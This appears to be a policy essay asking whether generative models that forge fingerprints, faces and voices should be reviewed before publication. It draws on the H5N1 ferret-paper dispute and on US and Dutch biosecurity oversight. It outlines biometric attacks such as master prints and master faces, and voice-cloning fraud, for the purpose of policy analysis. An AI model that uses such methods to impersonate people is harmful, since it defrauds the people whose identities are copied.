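# Should generative models that forge fingerprints, faces and voices be reviewed before publication?

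## What is being forged, and what review before publication means

Prepublication review assesses the risk of misuse before a research paper or its materials become public, and it can change or stop publication. Biologists know the practice best because much of their work is dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose, such as learning how a virus spreads, but could also be used to cause harm. Machine learning research can be dual-use too. Generative models, programs that learn from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, can imitate identity markers, which are features that people or machines use to recognise a person, such as a fingerprint, face, voice or signature. Research is impersonation-capable, whatever its purpose, if its method, code or model can produce a convincing imitation of an identity marker. For example, a studio could use a voice model to dub an actor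 into Spanish, and a fraudster could use the same model to impersonate the actor in a call to the actor's bank.

Whether the biologists' practice would suit this work depends partly on what a forgery has to fool, which parts of a project a misuser needs, and when someone could still withhold them.

### How a matcher decides

Many forgeries have to fool a matcher, software that compares a submitted marker with a stored one and accepts or rejects it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests matchers. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by NIST fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara, explains how they work using a phone as an example. During setup, the phone takes several readings of the owner's finger or face and stores a mathematical summary of them, called a template. At each later attempt to unlock it, the phone makes a new template and computes a similarity score between the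 two. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the phone unlocks.

Two readings of the same finger never agree exactly, so the threshold has to leave some room for the owner, and strangers can slip through the same room. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts:

false match rate = (pairs of different people that score above the threshold) ÷ (all pairs of different people tested)

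The false non-match rate is how often the system makes the opposite error and rejects the real owner. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

In an invented example, a tester has 1,000,000 pairs of fingerprints, each pair from two different people, and a matcher that scores them from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, 100 pairs score above it, so the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 70 leaves 10 pairs above it, a rate of 1 in 100,000, but locks out more owners. A thief who tries one finger on a phone set at 60 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it. Trying five different fingers, if each try is independent, raises the chance to 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 1 in 2,000.

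NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard for checking identity online, also requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. The test behind this figure assumes a "zero-effort impostor", someone who presents their own finger or face without trying to imitate another person's. NIST warns that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", and adds that markers are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass. The standard therefore accepts a marker only alongside a physical device the person holds, limits the number of failed attempts, and forbids voice comparison.

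### Copying, inventing, and matching many

A generative model can copy a particular person's fingerprint, face or voice. The misuser needs a sample from the target, such as a recording or a photograph, and succeeds if a matcher or, as often happens, a human being takes the copy for that person. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, mention criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Because an employee judged the voice instead of a matcher, engineers had no threshold to adjust, and a rule about login systems would have offered no protection.

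Inventing a person is a different act because it doesn't attack anyone's stored template, and the false match rate has little to do with it. It undermines the assumption that a face in a profile picture belongs to somebody. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, point out that makers of fake accounts used to take photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could trace. That search can't find the source of a generated face because there is no original photograph.

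The least intuitive forgery is a single biometric marker that matches many people. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) searched the output of a fingerprint-generating network for images that a commercial matcher would accept as belonging to as many people as possible. With the matcher set to a false match rate of 0.1%, one synthetic print matched 22.5% of the people in the test set. Part of the difference between those two rates comes from the way phones store fingerprints. The database held 12 partial prints per person, and matching any one of them was enough. If the 0.1% applies to each comparison separately, an ordinary stranger's print would have matched about 1.2% of people, so the synthetic print matched almost twenty times as many.

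The false match rate does not guarantee protection against these forgeries because it is an average over ordinary people. Templates are spread unevenly, and a marker made to fall in a crowded region is close to many people's templates at once, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the victim. For faces, several follow-up studies had found that the attack worked only against outdated systems, but *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports crafted faces that got past current ones. Given 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as a zero-effort impostor would.

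A model built only to invent fingerprints can also be able to pass for other people's. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that their network's random output, before any search, already had about twice the false match rate of real prints. A reviewer who asked only what the model was for would have missed this.

### What a project can release, and when someone can review it

"Publishing the research" can mean releasing any of several things. The table orders them by how much work each leaves to the recipient. Its account of who gains draws on Shevlane and Dafoe and on Ovadya and Whittlestone.

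| What becomes public | What the recipient still has to do | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that something is possible | Find a method, then do everything below | Capable people who had not thought of it |
| The paper | Write the code, collect data, train a model | Skilled groups just short of finding the method themselves |
| The code | Get data and computing power, train a model | People who can run software but could not write it from a paper |
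| The model weights | Set the model up and run it | People who could not afford the training |
| A finished product | Use it | Anyone, including people with a weak motive |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people publication helps most, who are able to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. This zone is different for each row of the table, so withholding one item may stop one group of misusers but not another.

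The rows are only roughly in order of danger, though. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a developer who has released weights can stop distributing them but cannot revoke existing copies, usually cannot see how people use them, and can do little when users ignore the licence. A finished product that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to use but also easier to police, because the developer can block customers. A voice-cloning website that vets its users may therefore do less harm than a set of weights that takes an afternoon to install.

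There are several options between releasing work and withholding it. Redaction means publishing a paper without the details that would help someone misuse it. In a staged release, the developer makes a model or its findings available in steps, with time between them to watch for harm or prepare defences. Managed access gives sensitive material only to approved users under agreed conditions. Authors also improvise their own compromises, as Paik and colleagues did when they published their full paper but, to avoid misuse, only a minimal part of their code.

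Review can happen when a funder decides whether to pay for a project, when an institution lets the work begin, when a journal or conference receives the manuscript, and when a developer is about to release the model. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, treats the spread of results as a continuum from first idea to printed article. It quotes an earlier committee, chaired by Gerald Fink, which warned that by the time a manuscript is ready, researchers have often given talks and consulted colleagues, so much of the substance is already out. The Fink committee therefore wanted review to begin at the earliest stages, but it also wanted a check at publication, which spreads results most widely. The National Academies add that a restriction at this last stage hurts researchers most, because their careers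 depend on publishing. The dispute over two H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 began at this stage.

In machine learning the fourth point matters more, because a model's weights can be released separately from the paper. If the weights are already online when a conference reviewer reads the manuscript, the reviewer can ask for a franker discussion of risks but cannot prevent the release.

Reviewers also need a rule for choosing which projects to review. Almost any work in the life sciences could count as dual-use, so US policy singles out dual use research of concern (DURC), which is research that can reasonably be expected to produce something directly usable to threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. Using a cloned voice to drain one person's bank account does not fit that list well. Machine learning researchers could adopt a similarly narrow category,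 but they would have to define it themselves.

### From publication to harm

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards that research can create. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm without modifying it. It mostly helps those with little skill or only a slight motive, such as people who deceive strangers for fun. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code, training data or a trained model, that helps people who have some technical ability but no researchers of their own. An attention hazard is the idea itself, as when a demonstration alerts a telephone scammer to the uses of voice cloning. Reducing one hazard can make another worse. Saying little about cloned-voice scams keeps the idea from scammers, but telephone companies may need public alarm before they spend money on making caller numbers harder to fake.

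The same authors use voice cloning to illustrate the steps between a hazard and actual harm. The first step is awareness. Groups that already doctor voice clips for political ends will notice a cloning demonstration sooner than others. A scammer who sees how the tool could be used may still have to convince a superior that it is worth its cost.

The next stage is deployment, where most of the practical obstacles lie. The group needs someone who can operate the technique. It also has to reproduce the result from whatever is public, and perhaps get around safeguards such as a watermark or a check that the speaker consented. Deployment is easier if the new tool fits into an existing operation. Telephone fraud is a good fit because the fraudsters already make the calls and have the stories, so they only need to change the voice. Conditions outside the group also matter. For example, when Ovadya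 and Whittlestone wrote, a caller in the United States could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number.

The last stage is sustained use, which depends on whether the technique benefits misusers and whether they can tell that it does. They may drop a technique that banks detect quickly, or one whose returns they cannot measure.

Movement along this route is hard to reverse, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet". Once a technique is easy to use and has proved profitable, nobody can make it difficult again. This weakens a common defence of openness, that a technique has been around for years without causing trouble. Their example is Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. Three years after it appeared, nobody had made it into a product that ordinary people could easily use, which may explain the lack of abuse better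 than the idea that the method is harmless. Delaying release may also slow the ratchet and leave time to build defences, even if everything is eventually released. However, Ovadya and Whittlestone rely on reasoning and give no figures for how often techniques stall at each stage or how much time a delay gains.

### When review has reduced misuse

Review before publication reduces misuse only if less misuse occurs than would have occurred without it, counting misuse of other tools as well. Suppose a laboratory withholds a voice model after a review, and the police record 300 cloned-voice frauds in the following year. If release would have led to 500, the review prevented 200. If fraudsters already had tools that were nearly as good, release might have led to 305, and the review prevented five. Even a year with no recorded fraud would be weak evidence that the review worked, since perhaps nobody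 wanted the model or nobody recorded the frauds.

The missing half of that comparison is what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it, getting it from one another, or reading another team's publication. They want researchers to ignore that last possibility when deciding whether to publish. If every team reasons that another will publish regardless, all of them publish, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This advice is sound for choosing a policy, but measuring what a single review achieved requires taking other teams' publications into account. A review that had no effect by itself might still have worked if every team had followed the same rule.

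Publication can also prevent misuse by helping defenders, but this argument is stronger when a forgery has to fool software than when it has to fool a person. Bontrager and colleagues justify their attack as a concrete threat for designers to protect against, and a manufacturer can alter a fingerprint matcher's software. A cloned voice on the telephone is harder to defend against. People rely on the sound of a voice to tell who is speaking, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that anyone could easily "patch" such a useful habit. Automatic detection might mean monitoring private calls.

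Researchers seldom assess in full how much risk an openly released model adds to what closed models and older technology already pose, which Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk. Their method is to name the threat, establish how much of it already exists and how well present defences cope, show what the open model adds, judge how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Ovadya and Whittlestone's treatment of voice cloning did well on the threat and the assumptions, but included very little direct comparison with closed models or other tools. An incomplete analysis may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show that openness increased it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations of models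 with public weights still do not compare them systematically with closed models and older technology.

The length of the observation period also matters. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) report that full disclosure of software flaws leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. Counting attacks for only a month could make disclosure look worse than counting them for a year.

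Convincing evidence would come from something close to an experiment. Researchers could compare the misuse of two voice models of similar quality, one public and one withheld, if investigators could tell which tool each fraudster had used. They could also compare reliable counts of misuse from before and after a withheld model leaked. The National Academies found in 2017 that nobody collects figures across journals on how many papers editors reject or alter over fears of misuse, so biology's longer experience does not provide a ready answer.

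## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to publish two bird flu papers without the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The board's members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". Both papers had appeared in full by the following June. The board's role was advisory. Only the Dutch government claimed legal power over either paper, relying on export rules meant to stop the spread of weapons.

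### Two ferret studies and a request to redact

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people. About 60% of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, though Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that such figures cover only confirmed cases and that the true death rate is probably much lower. Most of these people had caught it from birds, and scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble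 human ones.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Accounts differ on how the papers reached the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government on life-science research that could be misused. According to Enemark, the editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the NIH, which passed it on. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their worries to the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. In both accounts, the review began after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had presented the main finding in Malta.

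On 20 December the board gave its unanimous advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions, leave out the methods and other details that would allow replication, and add an explanation of the work's purpose and safety measures. The health department agreed and sent the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

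In an article the next month, the board's members wrote that a person, organisation or government could use the full papers to develop a similar virus, and that the possible harm was unusually large. They also thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. They therefore tried to release the finding but withhold the method. One member, David Franz, said he worried about giving information to amateurs or terrorists.

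On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* counts 40 researchers behind the pause, which in the end lasted about a year. The pause applied only to new experiments, but the journals chose to hold back the two finished papers as well.

### Why redaction failed

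The board's plan to publish shortened papers also required a secure way to share the full text with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for it. The US government said in December that it was working on one, and at the end of March the board was still calling for it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) discussed the problem in Geneva on 16 and 17 February with 22 participants, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They then asked which laboratories would qualify for the full text, who would decide, how to send it safely, and whether it would stay confidential once many people had it. The laboratories that track flu viruses were scattered across countries with different laws. The participants agreed that nobody could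 quickly set up a system for restricted sharing and that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. For public health reasons, they preferred full disclosure once there was a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of the safety and security questions it raised.

Some participants also argued that redaction would achieve little even with a working channel, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This is convincing about specialists, but Franz was worried about amateurs, who may be unable to fill a gap that an expert fills in a week. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that redaction would harm health laboratories, since their virologists could presumably work out the missing details too. The lack of any channel was a stronger objection to redaction.

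Diplomacy was also a reason not to redact the papers. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's member states had adopted a framework for sharing samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Enemark reports that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, warned the board in March 2012 that redaction might endanger this agreement. A country that supplied a virus and was then denied the useful results would have less reason to send another sample.

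The editors did not want to withhold the details on these terms either. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that full publication was the journal's default because there was no way to get the information to the scientists and health officials who needed it. The board's compromise therefore depended on a system that neither the board nor the journals could provide.

Restricted sharing did work on a very small scale. Six members of the Dutch government wrote to parliament on 7 March, in a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that they had licensed the transfer of Fouchier's data to the Geneva meeting under strict conditions, for a small circle of health experts. Enemark later proposed a permanent arrangement, a "permit for targeted export". Researchers would list the people who should receive the findings, and the government would approve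 the list and pay the direct costs of sending the material. A journal's editor could vouch for its scientific quality. Enemark concedes that scientists' careers would gain less from this than from publication. The government would also pass the findings to every state in the treaty that bans biological weapons, to avoid any suspicion of a secret programme, so the permit would be a much better barrier against amateurs than against hostile governments. It would also be far harder to supervise laboratories around the world that need the data for years than the 22 people who read it under guard for two days in Geneva.

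### The board changes its mind

The US government called the board back on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had by then in effect ruled out redaction, and members had to vote for full publication or none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

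The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. They disagreed most about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. The majority concluded that the altered viruses in the two papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The six dissenters concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that some of his viruses appeared to be as lethal as the strain they came from, and that someone could misuse the information soon. Kawaoka's paper troubled them less because he had worked with less virulent strains.

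The majority had changed their minds partly because Fouchier had rewritten his paper. He and the board's acting chair, Paul Keim, explained this at a press conference that Yong (2012) described in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The new version contained no new data, but it made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. In CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Alberts said the virus had killed ferrets only after researchers gave them extremely high doses directly. Keim suspected that the board would have rejected the papers in their original form. He also cautioned that ferrets are imperfect models for people, so their survival did not rule out danger.

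The majority cited new, unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild to argue that publication would have benefits. Knowing which genetic changes mattered might help health agencies spot dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful results. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

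Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, objected to how the meeting was run. In a letter to the NIH dated 12 April and leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that its agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that the experts who spoke were mostly flu researchers with an interest in the result, and that the organisers had not invited the disinterested scientists he had suggested. Speakers promised benefits for surveillance, but no front-line surveillance workers were there. He called the classified security briefing useless. He thought that dropping redaction only postponed the problem, because Fouchier already had another result that would raise it again. NIH officials had not responded when Maher's article appeared.

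Osterholm was on the losing side, but he supported this kind of research in general, so he is harder to dismiss as an opponent of the field. By the board's own account, it heard from public health officials, security experts and journal editors as well as flu specialists, from the United States and abroad. This partly answers the charge that it heard too narrow a range of views, but the account does not show how much time each group had, or whether anyone without a stake in the research examined the claimed benefits. Outsiders could not check the new evidence or the briefing because both were confidential.

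The restricted choice also makes the 12 to 6 vote hard to interpret. A member who still preferred redaction, but thought full publication better than none, would have voted with the majority. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the NIH should never have funded the work, called the reversal a practical decision. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably have leaked.

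Secrecy also caused problems. For months the press and public believed that the airborne virus was as deadly as wild H5N1 strains, and Fouchier did not feel free to correct them while the journal and then the board were considering his paper. Ehrlich writes that leaks and misreporting damaged the board's credibility while its members, sworn to confidentiality, could not reply.

The US government accepted the board's advice in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The review delayed the papers by some months and made Fouchier's clearer, but it did not keep the methods from anyone.

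### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. A 2009 European Union regulation requires a licence to export certain dual-use goods and technology from the EU. It covers highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and counts emailing technical information abroad as an export. Because *Science* is based in the United States, the Dutch government decided that sending it the manuscript required a licence. Enemark calls this the first such demand in Europe. Sending the manuscript without a licence was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

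In its letter of 7 March, the government said it would not simply accept the WHO's conclusion because the Geneva meeting was meant to judge the research from a public health standpoint, and no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. The government wanted someone to assess the proliferation risk too. On 23 April it brought thirty experts in public health, science, security and non-proliferation to The Hague. According to another letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), they included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of both journals and officials from Indonesia and Vietnam. The meeting was not meant to reach conclusions.

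Fouchier applied under protest, and on 27 April the responsible state secretary, Henk Bleker, granted the licence. The very short letter from Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, gives two considerations: the US board's positive advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The only legally binding decision in the case therefore rested partly on a non-binding vote, taken at the meeting Osterholm thought was rigged. Under the regulation, the Dutch officials too could only allow full publication or refuse the licence.

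Erasmus then challenged the requirement itself in court, arguing that the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain both applied. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It held that exemptions from a rule against weapons proliferation must be narrow, that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic. The court also found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish as one sign of this. By that reasoning, a result new enough for a leading journal could hardly ever count as already public.

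Scientists criticised the ruling in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, an article from CIDRAP News, the news service of Osterholm's centre. The American virologist Andrew Pekosz said that export licences were meant for tangible things on a clear list. Fouchier estimated that the rule would require permits for hundreds of papers a year across the EU. He also noted that the list did not include H7N9, a bird flu strain that had killed 43 people in China that year, so the ruling would not affect similar experiments on it.

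In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding any of this. It said that Fouchier no longer had a legal interest to defend because he had received his licence, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped to develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, said the common opinion was that scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who wanted to contest the rule should sue before applying. He also pointed out that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although the article could reach the rest of the world within minutes.

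The government maintained that the ruling left export control intact, but van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, still found its legal basis unclear. In practice the rule seems to have been applied very little. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for 'dangerous' research* reports, citing the foreign ministry, that nobody in the Netherlands applied for a licence to publish a scientific paper in 2014 or 2015. If Fouchier's estimate was even roughly right, it is more likely that authors were relying on the exemptions or not thinking about the rule than that Dutch laboratories produced nothing that needed a licence.

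### Testing the outcome

Supporters of full publication predicted specific benefits. Fouchier said that health workers who recognised a dangerous virus in the field could try to eradicate it there, and that if this failed, scientists would have gained months by already having tested vaccines and drugs against it. But even Keim had said before the reversal that he was not at all confident that surveillance could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, or that the vaccines were good enough if it did.

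Showing that the forecasts came true would require a case in which a health agency recognised a threatening change in a wild virus because of these two papers, and then acted differently. General progress against bird flu is weaker evidence because agencies learn about the virus from many sources. Three years after publication, the Dutch government still described the benefits as possibilities, telling parliament in *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015) that knowledge from such experiments could contribute to vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests. There is still a scientific case for the research, however. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, written after H5N1 had spread to cattle, argues that it is a mistake to look only at existing viruses, because pandemics come from viruses that evolve.

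Misuse is even harder to judge from the record. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone causing an outbreak with such a virus was 1 in 10,000 a year before publication, and that publication raised it to 1 in 1,000. The chance of fourteen years without an attack would be about 99.9% without the increase and 98.6% with it. These chances are so close that fourteen quiet years could not reveal even a tenfold increase in risk. Yet the increase might matter a great deal, since a single attack could kill millions. Fraud with cloned voices is easier to measure. If criminals try it thousands of times a year, a tenfold rise would be obvious wherever cases are counted.

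The lack of a recorded attack also has explanations unrelated to whether publication was wise. The Dutch government told parliament in 2015 that a biological attack was not very likely, partly because an effective weapon is technically very complex to make, although the consequences could be very great. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that using such knowledge depends on how a group is organised and managed, and that these qualities do not transfer easily. If so, attackers might have failed whether they had the full paper, the redacted one or neither.

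Fouchier and two colleagues went further and argued that publication added no risk, because the methods for making similar viruses were already in print. Enemark answers that a scientific paper also collects scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. That is a good reason to expect some added risk, but it does not show how much. Michael Imperiale, another member of the board, would therefore require researchers to make a convincing case that the risk of publishing was insignificant. Enemark thinks this too cautious. He argues that a pandemic eventually ends and governments can soften its effects, whereas some environmental damage is permanent. The comparison is unpersuasive, since the deaths would be permanent too. He argues more convincingly that withholding results also does harm if they would have helped to stop a natural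 outbreak.

Accidents are a separate problem. The board had feared in 2011 that full papers would encourage more laboratories to work with the altered viruses, some of them perhaps less careful than the one in Rotterdam. Enemark quotes an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a scientist somewhere being accidentally infected approaches 20% over ten years. Fouchier replied that research had never set off a virus pandemic. By 2014 the argument among virologists had largely moved from terrorism to laboratory safety. Redaction can reduce the risk of accidents only by discouraging other laboratories from repeating the work, so it does not reduce the risk at the laboratory that already has the virus.

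### Whether an earlier review would have helped

Almost everyone involved thought the review had come too late. Like the Fink committee before it, the board wanted the risk of misuse dealt with early in the research. The day before the board voted, the US government had issued a new policy requiring federal agencies to screen projects on certain dangerous pathogens. Keim said the policy influenced his judgment, because he worried most about what the next experiment would be. The Dutch government wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015) that an export licence was its only legal means of preventing publication, and that licensing came up only at the end of a project.

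Fouchier's work had passed earlier checks. Van der Bruggen recalls that Fouchier obtained the NIH funding four or five years before the Malta announcement, that the laboratory raised its containment level for the project, and that nobody accused the team of breaking a rule. Fouchier had even sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code. But the rules mainly dealt with containing the virus, and the trouble began over what the researchers could make public.

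Van der Bruggen adds that the team was surprised by its own success, which suggests a limit to what reviewers can foresee at an early stage. Ehrlich, however, thinks the funder should have noticed the problem at the design stage and required a plan for communicating the results, because making a pathogen more transmissible was one of seven kinds of experiment that the Fink committee had singled out for scrutiny in 2004. Her argument holds even if nobody could have predicted the result. Fouchier had asked for money to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne, and a reviewer could have asked what he would publish if it could.

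The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a standing committee that would advise scientists on such questions at the start of a project and as results came in. In October 2015 the Dutch government declined to create it, saying that research institutions and existing government offices could do the job.

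## Committees and funders that review risky biology

The United States had already given a similar job to its research institutions by the time the Dutch government turned down a national committee. A 2014 federal policy covered institutions that took federal money for life-science research and worked with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Each had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that looks for dual use research of concern (DURC) and works out how to limit the risks. The NIH separately requires an institutional biosafety committee wherever it pays for research with engineered genetic material.

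The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes both committees in *High Risk Research* (2026). A biosafety committee checks a laboratory's facilities, working practices and training to make sure it can contain the organisms it works with. An IRE considers whether someone could misuse what a project produces, and it requires a plan from the researchers that covers how they will communicate their results. The IRE is therefore the closest thing American biology has to a compulsory prepublication review, although it usually meets before there is anything to publish. An institution may use all or part of its biosafety committee as its IRE. That saves time, but it can leave questions of misuse to people who joined the committee for their knowledge of laboratory safety.

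### From the Fink report to the executive order

The government did not turn a list of experiments like the Fink committee's into a rule until March 2012, eight years after the committee's report and during the H5N1 dispute. The first DURC policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The 2014 policy gave research institutions a role in this oversight. The lists made it easy to tell whether a project fell under the rules, but they left out experiments that made an unlisted virus more dangerous.

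Later in 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that several high-profile safety and security incidents that year had also led the White House to order a wider evaluation of the rules.

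According to a meeting summary from the NSABB (2016), the board that had handled the H5N1 papers, an outside contractor analysed the risks and benefits of this research before the board made its recommendations. The board wanted extra federal oversight only for the few experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

The special review that replaced the pause in 2017 covered only this narrow group. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use such an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A panel there judged the proposal against eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks and whether the researchers could respond to an accident. The funding agency did not have to follow the panel's recommendation.

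In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged all these rules into one policy, which was to start in May 2025. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the merged policy still let the agencies that pay for research decide which experiments needed the tougher review. The NIH was due to start collecting the new paperwork from grant holders on 6 May, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that instructed OSTP to revise or replace the policy. That July, Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted that the older policies still applied.

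The order also stopped work directly. In June 2025 the NIH ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" projects in foreign countries that the government considers a threat or that lack adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) counts 40 suspended projects in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concern tuberculosis, an odd disease to dominate a list of pandemic threats because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

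### How the July 2026 policy works

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in any country. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the older DURC policies and include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist medicines or escape detection, and widening the range of hosts it can infect.

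The rule now applies to any pathogen, not just the 15 agents once listed. Under the older DURC policies, a project that met the definition could continue with a plan to limit the risk, but now it loses its funding.

Committees still review "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which might lead to one of the seven outcomes. Research falls into this category if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. These projects can receive federal money only after an outside body has reviewed them.

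Before applying for a grant, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The investigator must consider informational risks as well as biological ones. The harm that makes research dangerous can include an "information hazard", so a result that would be harmful to publish can count even if the organism never leaves the laboratory. An official at the institution then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. If the investigator answers no, the proposal proceeds like any other unless the institution or the funding agency notices a problem, so the later steps depend on the judgement of the person who wants the grant.

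If the project may meet a definition, the investigator and the IRE together write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. The IRE must have at least five members with relevant life-science expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee, but it doesn't require anyone who understands how criminals, terrorists or hostile states operate.

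If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the investigator and the IRE prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Waiting until then saves them from writing a long document for a proposal the agency would have rejected. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. It can also include tighter cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory, and disclosure to journal publishers before the authors submit a manuscript.

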